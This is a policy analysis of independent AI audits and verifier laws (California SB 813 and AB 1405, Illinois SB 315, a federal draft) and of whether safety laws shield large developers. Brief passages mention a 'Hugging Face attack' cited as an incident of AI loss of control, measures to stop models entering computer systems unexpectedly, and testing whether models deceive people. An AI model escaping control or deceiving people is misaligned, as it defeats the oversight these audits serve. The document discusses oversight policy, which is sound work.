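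Competition between developers gives evaluators some protection. If OpenAI excluded METR while Anthropic, Google and Meta still let it in, customers and journalists would ask why. That protection disappears if the developers agree on common terms, as they might through the planned Standards Authority. A legal right of entry would be stronger. The closest equivalent for OpenAI so far may be a lawsuit. ITPro reports that California sued the company in November, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. A court can order OpenAI to hand over documents, whether or not they are on an agreed list.

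### The White House deadline

OpenAI has linked its programme to the voluntary accord it signed at the White House on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The signatories promised to monitor what their systems can do and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices.

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and set deadlines. CNA (2026) reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to have an outside auditor and an internal team overseeing the safety of its models. The companies are also to announce by then a process for controlling their models, including measures to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet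 by then to review compliance.

In early December it was too soon to say who would comply. OpenAI could cite four assessors and Anthropic could cite Accenture, but whether they count depends on what the accord means by an auditor. OpenAI has probably done enough if an auditor is someone who evaluates models, but not if an auditor must check that a company follows its own safety rules, because none of its four assessors has that job. It was less clear whom the other signatories would hire. The accord carries no legal penalty for missing the deadline or for choosing a friendly auditor.

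An auditor hired on 31 December would also have only about 20 working days before the board committee is due to meet, roughly the minimum that AEF-1 suggests for a single evaluation.

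## State laws that create independent verifiers

California began to define who counts as an AI auditor on 9 September 2026, nearly three weeks before the companies signed the White House accord. That day, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, under which the state will recognise some private assessors as independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register.

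### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2023. Scholl, who opposes the idea, outlines it in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. A government sets the results that developers must achieve and licenses private bodies to check that they do. The government can take away the licence of a body that lets developers miss those results.

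A government might decide, for example, that a model may give useful help with a weapon in no more than one of every 100,000 attempts to get such help. One verifier could hire people to attack the model and another could automate the attacks, without the government having to choose between them. Verifiers would have a commercial reason to invent better tests, and legislators would not have to write technical rules that soon went out of date.

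Dean Ball, a policy writer who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, proposed a voluntary version that year. Developers who joined would get protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Fathom, a non-profit run by Andrew Freedman, promotes a similar scheme and sponsored SB 813. Hadfield and Clark would let a private regulator penalise the developers it oversees, but Scholl points out that a verifier under Fathom's proposal could only refuse certification, and would lose a client by doing so.

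### How SB 813 lost its liability shield and its standards

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the successive versions of a California bill. Under the first version on AI, the state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify models. A developer facing a claim for injury or property damage would have had a defence if its model was certified at the time. The next version reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could overcome with evidence. Legislators later removed the presumption too.

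By June 2026, the bill had been amended to create a seven-member state commission that would write a minimum standard and an "advanced" one. The test under the advanced standard would have been whether a model's risk was appropriate, given its uses and the harm it could do. The final law has no commission and no such standard. It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for recognising verifiers and procedures for suspending them by 1 January 2028. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods.

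California therefore judges the verifiers but has not committed to deciding how safe a model must be. This differs greatly from regulatory markets, in which the government sets the outcome that everyone else works towards. Without a required outcome, one recognised verifier could pass a model that helps with a weapon once in 100,000 attempts and another could pass one that helps once in 1,000, without either breaking a rule.

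Developers don't have to hire a verifier. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* advises that an audit can help reduce liability. The clause refers to whether an audit took place, not whether the developer passed it, so a court will have to decide how much weight to give a bad result.

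Business groups had opposed the stronger version of the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis from July, lists the trade association TechNet as opposed and the California Chamber of Commerce as opposed unless the bill was amended. The Chamber argued that a seven-member commission could not know enough to set standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other use of AI. Two months later, the commission was no longer in the bill. The timing fits Carpenter and Moss's description of capture, but there is no evidence that the Chamber's letter caused the change, and its point about expertise was reasonable.

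Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears on the committee's list of supporters and opponents. In June, Anthropic had published a plan that asked for much more than SB 813 provides, including mandatory evaluation by outsiders who could read its unredacted risk reports and publish their criticisms. The plan also suggested licensing evaluators and paying them from government money or a pooled fund. A developer that wanted only friendly oversight would not have needed to propose this, though Anthropic could also expect compliance to be easier for it than for competitors that had never worked with METR.

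### What AB 1405 requires of auditors

From January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out a "covered" AI audit in California must first register with the state. The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered audit as a check on the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs in order to comply with state law. After signing the two laws, Newsom issued an executive order that moved some of their deadlines forward by about a year, according to Mondaq.

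That definition seems to leave out much of what METR and Apollo do. Checking whether a developer followed its published safety plan could be a covered audit, but testing whether a model deceives people probably isn't. An evaluator that does only that kind of testing may therefore not be subject to AB 1405's conflict-of-interest rules, though it would have to meet SB 813's criteria if it wanted recognition as a verifier.

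The conflict-of-interest rules bar an auditor from checking its own earlier work and from taking on a client if another financial or business tie would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. It also cannot assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client in a job with material responsibility for what the audit covers. Reasonable payment from the client does not by itself count as a conflict. SB 813 likewise lets verifiers charge market rates to the developers they assess, provided that the payment does not depend on the result.

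An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could apply to the developer as soon as that work ends. The agency could restore the waiting period without new legislation, because it can adopt further professional standards.

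Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead of most of these. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the matter to the California Board of Accountancy. This arrangement saves accountants from complying with two similar codes, but the two regulators may judge the same conduct differently.

The auditor must give its report to the developer but need not publish it or send it to the state. The report must list important evidence that the auditor could not obtain. This list would help a customer or a judge decide how far to trust the audit, but the auditor has to give it only to the developer, which already knows what it withheld. Recognised verifiers must report every year to the agency and the Legislature on their methods, governance and funding, but not on what they found in developers' models. Neither law gives auditors a right to inspect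 a developer's internal systems or records.

California legislators have often considered compulsory audits and dropped them. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, they removed audit requirements from four other 2025 bills, including SB 53, the state's main law on frontier models. In opposing AB 1405, the Chamber, TechNet and two other associations argued that AI auditing barely existed as a profession and lacked standards, certification and accountability. They were largely right about that, and a registry is one way to start building the profession.

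### Compulsory audits in Illinois and Congress

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported it. The bill requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. According to the Assembly committee, the auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit and must report any important departure from the law's requirements. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the full report, and the developer publishes a summary.

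Developers still choose and pay the auditors. The law lists the subjects that the safety frameworks cover, but developers write the frameworks that auditors check them against. If a framework promises a week of testing before each release and the developer tests for a week, the audit should find no fault, even if the tests needed a month.

A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would address this weakness. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it for discussion in June. Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed verifier twice a year to judge whether their frameworks were adequate as well as whether they had followed them. Developers would also have to give the verifier prompt access to unredacted documents, records and staff. CAISI would license the verifiers, review their results and refer possible breaches to the attorney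 general. Its own public reports would give only aggregate findings, so customers might not learn which developers had failed.

Obernolte also supports the Frontier Act, which would put testing requirements into federal law, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The prospects for any such bill improved in November, when Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs, but that it would be much harder to get the 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes needed to override a veto by President Trump.

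### California's November proposals

In his executive order, Newsom also asked four experts to advise on stronger laws: Hadfield, Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich and Jason Goldman. Hadfield knows the subject very well, but she was not a neutral judge of independent verifiers because she had helped to invent the idea. The Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report, which the governor released on 18 November.

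The report recommends that the state set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Verifiers would turn the standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News, citing Anadolu). The state could also halt a model if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe.

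CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes two recommendations that bear on capture. The state would license verifiers and revoke the licences of those that were not independent or competent enough. The state would also consider assigning evaluations to verifiers, so that developers no longer hired their own.

None of this has legal force yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The table compares the two enacted California laws with the November proposals, Illinois's SB 315 and the federal draft.

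| Question | SB 813 and AB 1405 | November proposals | Illinois SB 315 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | Verifiers propose their own methods; registered auditors follow industry standards where these exist | The state; verifiers turn its standards into tests | The legislature lists subjects; each developer writes its own framework | The developer writes a framework; the verifier judges whether it is adequate |
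| Who pays and chooses the assessor? | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer pays; the state might choose | The developer | The developer, from licensed verifiers |
| Who controls access? | The developer | Verifiers would have a right to sufficient access | Auditors can see what they reasonably need | Verifiers can see unredacted records and question staff |
| Who decides what to publish? | The developer receives the report and need not publish it | Regulators would see everything; publication is unclear | The developer publishes a summary; officials can read the rest | CAISI publishes aggregate findings |
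| Who can impose a penalty? | The state can remove an auditor; neither law adds a penalty for developers | The state could revoke licences and halt a model in an emergency | Unclear, though the attorney general can read the reports | CAISI can discipline verifiers and refer developers to the attorney general |

### Would verifiers compete to be lenient?

Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, objects that verifiers would compete on speed and price. A developer in a hurry would prefer a verifier that took three weeks to one that took three months. Some customers would not mind, because much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on other people. Scholl's main precedent is the credit rating agencies, which had government recognition but still pleased the banks that paid them. He adds that penalties for lenient work tend to be small and to come years later. The accountants of FTX,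 the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of $745,000.

Freedman argued in the publication Transformer that verifiers can separate factual questions from political ones. Elected officials would decide how much risk to accept, and verifiers would measure whether a model stayed within that limit. A minister who wanted a favoured company's model on sale would then have to defend the risk openly, because someone else would have measured it. Competition is also supposed to push verifiers to get better at measuring safety, a pressure that a government laboratory with no rivals might lack.

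Scholl replies that vaccines are still politically contested even though they are safe. This is a good reply to anyone who expects verifiers to end the argument about AI. But doctors still rely on vaccine trials while politicians argue about them, and independent measurements of AI models could be useful in the same way. The reply also doesn't address the part of Freedman's case that California has dropped. Officials there have not yet said how much risk they will accept, so verifiers under SB 813 would have to make that political choice themselves.

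California's rule against tying a verifier's pay to its results does little to address Scholl's objection, because a verifier can still lose its next contract over a critical report. Neither law limits how often a developer can change verifiers or requires it to disclose abandoned audits. Registered auditors must keep their records for ten years, so a claimant's lawyers might obtain them in a lawsuit, but only after the harm has happened.

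The threat of losing recognition should restrain verifiers more, provided the agency can tell which ones are lenient. It couldn't tell by waiting for accidents. If a lenient verifier had passed 20 models, each with a 1% chance a year of causing a serious accident, the chance of three years without one would be 0.99^60, or about 55%. For a careful verifier whose 20 models each had a 0.1% chance, it would be about 94%. After three years without accidents, the agency would have learned little about which verifier was lenient.

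Repeating a sample of each verifier's tests would reveal leniency much sooner, as the re-checks in Gujarat did. SB 813 does not require this. It lets the agency suspend a verifier that fails to follow appropriate standards or whose conduct casts doubt on its competence, but someone has to discover the problem first. Members of the public can report misconduct by registered auditors. Employees who do so may be the agency's best source of information, and AB 1405 forbids auditors to punish them.

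In California, where audits are voluntary, the more likely problem for now is that few developers will request one. They also have little reason to shop around for a lenient auditor, because the certificate gives no firm protection in court. Scholl's objection is more serious where audits are compulsory, as in Illinois, because every large developer must find an auditor and has reason to look for a lenient one. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law.

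If the state assigned verifiers, they would no longer be rewarded for leniency. Scholl thinks this would also remove the competition that is meant to improve the tests, since verifiers would get the same work however good they were. The state could preserve that competition by paying verifiers for accuracy, as the Gujarat reform did.

Assigning verifiers to developers without giving them a right of access would still leave them under pressure to stay on good terms with the developers. Rif Saurous of METR, which takes no fees from developers, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that the work continues. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, said evaluators had told her they had to be careful if they wanted companies to let them back in. These remarks are second-hand or general, and neither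 identifies a finding that anyone softened, but the speakers have little reason to invent the problem.

Computing costs can create a similar dependence. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as those involved in the attack, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). One test in SB 813 is whether a verifier has any "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses, and the agency will have to decide whether free credits count. The credits would be a heavy expense for a small non-profit, and OpenAI would worry about a competitor's model analysing its confidential records.

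### How the licensing authority could be captured

Developers also have a reason to try to capture the state agency that recognises verifiers, because influence over its criteria would affect every verifier's audits rather than just one's.

SB 813 requires the agency to convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety. The competing engineers will probably notice if one company proposes a test that only its own model can pass, but they may all welcome an easy test, so corrosive capture is the greater danger. The law does not fix how many seats each side gets or itself require the agency to publish who attends, but the agency must report the groups' findings to the Legislature and publish its criteria.

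The text of the two laws could also let in industry standards. The agency must consider practices that AI developers have published, and it should match its criteria to existing audit standards where practicable. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards". If the planned Standards Authority finishes its work before California does, its founders may have written much of what a Californian auditor checks. The agency could still reject a weak standard if it had staff who could recognise one.

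The auditor programme would need expert staff, and the agency estimated that running it would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025), which examined an earlier version of the bill. Registration fees can cover only reasonable costs. If 20 auditors registered and their fees paid for everything, each would owe between $250,000 and $500,000 a year, which could drive out university groups and small non-profits. If the fees were lower, the Legislature would have to make up the difference, and developers could lobby against that spending each year without criticising an audit.

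Verifiers also have their own interests. The supporters of SB 813 in July included Eticas, a company that audits algorithms and might gain business from the law. Firms that win early recognition may later ask for entry requirements that keep out newcomers. If few verifiers were recognised, the agency might hesitate to suspend one that several developers relied on. Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would remain.

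The dropped commission might have been somewhat harder to capture than the Government Operations Agency. The July amendments would have let legislative leaders appoint two of its members, after the advocacy group Encode warned against giving one branch of government too much influence. The agency answers to the governor, so a company that wants weak criteria needs to persuade only one office. But reserving commission seats for business would also have created risks, and a governor who supports strict oversight can act faster through an agency.

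*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes a single intermediary between developers and evaluators that would accredit and fund the evaluators. A developer that captured the clearinghouse would influence both who could evaluate and who got paid.

New York has chosen public testing instead of licensing private firms. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* describes a programme at Binghamton University in which more than 80 scientists will test advanced systems. They will use computers from a $500 million partnership between the state and private institutions. But the scientists can study only what the companies make public, so they could not test an unreleased model like those in the Hugging Face attack.

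## Do AI safety laws protect the largest developers?

Some opponents of state AI laws suspect that the largest developers want them. A law that looks strict to the public may cost OpenAI or Anthropic very little, while a new competitor struggles to comply. That would be entry-barrier capture, with safety as the justification. Three state bills can be used to test this suspicion. Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and signed a milder successor, SB 53, in 2025. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

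### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how such a law could come about. Many American communities banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the legal shops had to close. Politicians could please both groups while talking only about morality. The two groups didn't need to plan together or even speak to each other.

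Yandle thought that these coalitions tend to produce bad rules. A tax on Sunday alcohol sales might have reduced drinking as much as a ban did, and the money would have gone to the state instead of the bootleggers. An AI law can be assessed in the same way, by asking whether a different rule could make the public just as safe without keeping competitors out. Economists have applied the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to many American regulations but have not tested the theory systematically. The theory explains how a coalition could form, but each case needs its own evidence that one did.

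The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists who supported alcohol bans on moral grounds, and large developers to the bootleggers who profited from them. It accepts that many advocates are sincere, but argues that the effect on competition is the same whether or not they are. Large developers have a motive to support regulation because their market position is insecure. By R Street's account, the technical lead has passed between five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and prices adjusted for quality have fallen by about 80% since 2023. A company that expects to lose its lead within months might well want the government to slow its competitors.

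Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) explains why AI companies might succeed in capturing their regulators. According to law professor Gregory Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Metcalf points to rapid innovation, companies knowing more than regulators, and the concentration of resources in a few firms. Dickinson adds that hiring experts would only partly close the knowledge gap, because only the companies see how people use their systems and how engineers adjust them. He would rather leave AI to old, general laws, such as those on fraud and negligence.

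These conditions make capture easier, but they could help a company get a weak rule as easily as one that keeps out rivals. Dickinson's alternative also has a weakness, since a large developer can afford better lawyers than the people who sue it.

R Street would rely on competing private bodies instead of state laws, and cites credit rating agencies as an example of this working well. Rating agencies are a poor example, because before 2008 banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the agencies gave high ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed.

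### From Altman's licence to the accusation against Anthropic

The critics' best evidence is Sam Altman's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. Altman, the head of the leading AI company, said that a new agency should license any AI development above a certain level of capability and should be able to take the licence away. He was asking the state to control who may enter the market, which is one of the four things Stigler thought industries seek from it.

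A licensing requirement could hurt newcomers even if the agency treated everyone equally. Suppose approval takes six months. A developer already selling an earlier model can live on that income while it waits. A start-up with $50 million in the bank that spends $10 million a month will run out of money a month before approval.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, said that autumn that some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. Both men had interests of their own. Limits on giving models away would have hurt LeCun's employer, which did so, and Ng ran a fund that invests in start-ups.

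Altman's proposal was narrower than its critics often implied. OpenAI said at the time that companies and open-source projects below a high threshold of capability should not need a licence. Congress never created the licensing agency he proposed, and by May 2025 Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval before a company could release a model would be "disastrous". OpenAI had many more competitors by then, so if it had wanted licensing to protect it from them, it gave up the idea as their number grew.

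In October 2025 David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI, wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said was harming start-ups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had supported exempting companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from SB 53, California's AI safety law. He said start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had no reason to want fewer of them.

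The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* repeated the charge that safety laws protect the largest developers after Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for the government to be able to block models that fail independent safety tests. It compares him to a drug company that designs an approval process so costly that no generic drug can pass. The comparison fits the cost of approval but not its purpose, because a generic drug contains the same active ingredient as a drug that regulators have already approved, whereas a new frontier model may be able to do things that no earlier model could.

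### What the three bills required

Ng and LeCun were worried about licensing, but none of the three state bills would have created a licence. The table shows SB 1047 as the legislature passed it and the RAISE Act with the amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same as SB 53 |
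| Main duties | A safety plan, reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, the ability to shut a model down, incident reports | A published safety framework, a report on each new model, incident reports | A published safety framework, incident reports, registration with the state |
| Outside audit | Every year | None | None |
| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
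| Support from developers | Elon Musk, who owned xAI; Anthropic, with reservations | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, once Hochul signed it |
| Opposition from industry | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Y Combinator | Trade associations, including TechNet and Chamber of Progress | Andreessen Horowitz and the political network it funds |

SB 1047 was by far the most demanding. It would have let the state's attorney general sue a developer that failed to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as an attack that causes mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. For a model that cost $100 million in computing, the first fine could have reached $10 million.

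Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, an objection that is almost the reverse of the charge that safety laws protect the largest developers. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security.

SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. A large developer must write, publish and follow its own safety framework. It must report a serious safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had published such frameworks before the law existed, so complying took them little extra work. A company could support such a law to burden rivals that have no framework, but this would affect only large rivals, because the law exempts small ones from the requirement.

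Governor Hochul's amendments weakened the RAISE Act after New York's legislators passed it in June 2025. The version they passed forbade developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $30 million for a repeat offence. The amendments removed the ban and cut the highest fine to $3 million.

### How large a company has to be

Suppose a company rents chips at $2 an hour each, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. To reach the threshold of 10^26 operations, it would need about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $139 million before paying any staff. A rule with that threshold could therefore apply to very few start-ups in its first year.

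Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a threshold set at today's frontier will eventually cover much smaller firms, some of which may be unable to comply. If the price of computing halved twice, the training run in the example would cost $35 million. A developer could have spent that much and stayed exempt under SB 1047, which would have covered only models that passed both a cost threshold and a computing threshold. SB 53 has no cost threshold, so the same developer would have to report on its new models and on safety incidents, but the heaviest duties would not apply until its revenue passed $500 million.

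The first draft of SB 1047 would have been much worse for small companies. It covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, regardless of training cost. Ball estimates that algorithms become about 400% more efficient each year. Even if efficiency only quadrupled each year, a company could match a $100 million model from 2024 for about $1.6 million three years later. A small company might then have needed a safety plan and an annual audit for a model that was no longer remarkable. Legislators removed this clause and added the minimum training cost of $100 million. They would not have done so if they had aimed to keep newcomers out.

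Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that frontier AI laws should avoid the problem by regulating large developers instead of models. The revenue threshold in SB 53 goes some way towards this, and New York copied that threshold.

A revenue test favours newcomers. The June 2025 version of New York's bill applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for training. It would have covered a start-up that had raised $2 billion from investors and spent $300 million on training a model but had nothing to sell yet. The final version would exempt that start-up from the main duties because it has no revenue, even if its model were one of the most powerful in the world. A revenue test is therefore a very poor way to protect incumbents, and the stronger criticism is that it leaves a gap in safety.

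The thresholds still favour the largest companies over medium-sized ones. If complying with several state laws takes a team that costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, but only 0.025% for one with $20 billion. Even so, 1% of revenue is unlikely to determine which developers survive when a single training run costs far more than the team. Researchers have measured burdens of this kind for European data protection law, but these state laws are too new for comparable data to exist.

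### Open-weight models and the companies that depend on them

An AI safety law can hurt a small company it exempts if it leads a larger developer to stop releasing models the company relies on. Suppose a ten-person company spends $50,000 adapting one of Meta's open-weight models to read medical records. SB 1047 would have imposed many requirements on Meta but none on this company. If Meta had stopped publishing its best models as a result, the company would have had to pay a competitor such as OpenAI for access or use a worse model.

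SB 1047 would have created a problem for Meta, which releases open-weight models. The developer of such a model would have had to take reasonable care over modified versions until somebody else spent more than $10 million on modifying one. That duty is difficult to meet when users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded copy. Amendments removed an impossible requirement by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, but developers still faced uncertainty about their responsibility for modified versions.

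There were reasons not to exempt open-weight developers from SB 1047. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) reports that the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and Oracle, asked for open-source exceptions throughout the bill. These exceptions would have helped small companies that build on open models, but would also have freed Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, from many of the bill's requirements. If Meta's model could help someone cause a catastrophe, the harm would be the same whether or not the model was free to download. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the additional risk, but that this could change with later models.

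SB 53 is easier for open-weight developers because it mainly requires them to publish documents and report what they know. They may know less about incidents than a company that runs its model on its own computers, but the law doesn't hold them responsible for every modified copy of their models.

### Which developers wanted the bills

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which suggests that the bill was not designed to protect large AI developers. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and drive people out of California, and that the federal government should deal with the risks to national security. The best-known owner of an AI company to support the bill was Elon Musk, whose company xAI was barely a year old and trying to catch up.

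Large developers were accused of seeking these rules, but they tried to stop the most demanding of the three bills. Their opposition does not settle whether the bill would protect them, since a company may fight a law because it is expensive, even if it would hurt smaller rivals more.

Anthropic's position is harder to interpret. In July 2024 it said it would support SB 1047 only with changes, including one that would stop the state from penalising a developer before any harm had happened. Legislators adopted several of its suggestions, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. It was at first critical of the RAISE Act. In June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark said the fines could threaten smaller companies, which the bill's sponsors denied. His objection suggests that Anthropic did not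 want the law to hurt smaller companies.

Anthropic's changes to SB 1047 made the bill less strict for every developer, including Anthropic. A critic accusing the company of capture would therefore have a better case for corrosive capture, in which industry weakens regulation, than for the kind that protects large firms from competitors. The critic would still need to show that the changes left the public worse off, and the bill might not have passed without them.

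Anthropic's motives can be both sincere and self-interested, though people often argue as if they had to be one or the other. Suppose a developer spends $50 million a year on safety tests because its managers are worried, while its competitors spend nothing. A law requiring everyone to run the tests would remove the developer's disadvantage and also make the public safer. The developer's profit from the law is a reason to check whether the tests work and whether a cheaper test would work as well, but not a reason to reject the law.

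The charge of regulatory capture becomes more plausible as the duties become heavier. A duty to publish a safety framework would be unlikely to keep a competitor out of the market. Compulsory audits cost more, and a government power to block releases, which Amodei now supports, could delay a newcomer just as the licence Altman proposed could. Anyone who writes such a law needs to set time limits for decisions and keep the exemptions up to date, whatever Anthropic's motives are.

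### Safety as a reason not to regulate

Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that AI companies point to their own safety work to persuade governments that binding rules are unnecessary or premature. They call this "anti-regulatory AI".

Their most interesting example is the evaluation of models. Developers have promised to adopt stronger safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. They describe the tests as rigorous and apparently rely on them when deciding to release a model. But when governments propose laws, the same companies say the science of testing is too young for legislatures to require the tests. Amodei, commenting on SB 1047, called its immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." In 2023, OpenAI told the American government that it should concentrate on helping the science of evaluation mature.

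The two positions are not quite contradictory. Immature science is a fair argument against writing a particular test into a statute, since legislatures are slow to update laws, but it is a much weaker argument against requiring outside checks of developers' tests. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't prescribe any test, which is what Amodei asked for, and they don't require outside checks either.

Yew and Judge also describe how a request from industry can reappear in a law. Google asked the EU to leave open-source software outside the AI Act, arguing that it was important to innovation, and the final Act contains an exemption, though not for high-risk uses. This suggests that Google had some influence, but many academics and small developers wanted the same thing. Yew and Judge don't claim that the safety techniques are ineffective or that every company is insincere, and their examples can't show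 how often the strategy succeeds.

The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* reaches a similar view from the history of government safety work. It finds that most efforts in the name of safety have been voluntary and led by industry, and that concern about extreme risks brought governments and technology companies closer together. For example, the US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) worked on evaluations with Scale AI, which sells data and testing to developers.

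Critics accuse the same safety advocates of helping large companies to get regulation and of helping them to avoid it. Both can happen, in different places or at different times, but the changes to these three bills mostly reduced developers' duties. SB 1047 lost the state's power to penalise a developer before any harm occurred, SB 53 lost its audits, and the RAISE Act lost its ban on releasing dangerous models. These changes fit Yew and Judge's account better than Sacks's.

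### Lobbying for one federal rule

Companies have to disclose what they spend lobbying the federal government. OpenAI reported $260,000 in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic reported $280,000, $720,000 and just over $3 million in the same years. Meta, which also lobbies on many other subjects, reported more than $24 million in 2024. The disclosure forms name the bills and subjects a company discussed, but not whether it wanted more regulation or less.

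In their public statements, large AI developers mostly asked for federal rules that would override state laws. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed relief from state AI laws for developers who voluntarily cooperated with the federal government. Two months later, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws, which lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had reportedly supported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban, and the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1.

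Companies reasonably complain about having to follow different AI laws in different states. R Street counts more than 1,500 AI bills in state legislatures in a year, and keeping track of them would be harder for a start-up than for Google. One national rule could therefore help small companies more than large ones. New York reduced the problem a little by copying most of California's SB 53.

A single federal rule could increase or reduce regulation, depending on what it requires. If Congress replaced the state laws with a compulsory annual audit for every large developer, developers in most states would have more to do than before. If it replaced them with only a requirement to publish a safety framework, Illinois would lose its compulsory audits and the total amount of regulation would fall. The 2025 ban would have replaced the state laws with nothing. A company that asks for a federal framework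 without saying what should be in it could therefore be asking for more regulation or less.

The large developers mostly wanted fewer state rules and a federal rule they could accept. Anthropic, the main exception, also wanted a national standard but supported state laws until there was one. OpenAI had moved partway toward Anthropic's position by 2026, when it publicly supported the Illinois bill.

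### The super PACs of 2026

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on American elections, fought over AI in 2026. Leading the Future received money from Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that, by the network's own account, it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Public First, which Anthropic helped fund, wanted stricter rules. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, the main dispute between such groups is whether a national system should override state laws.

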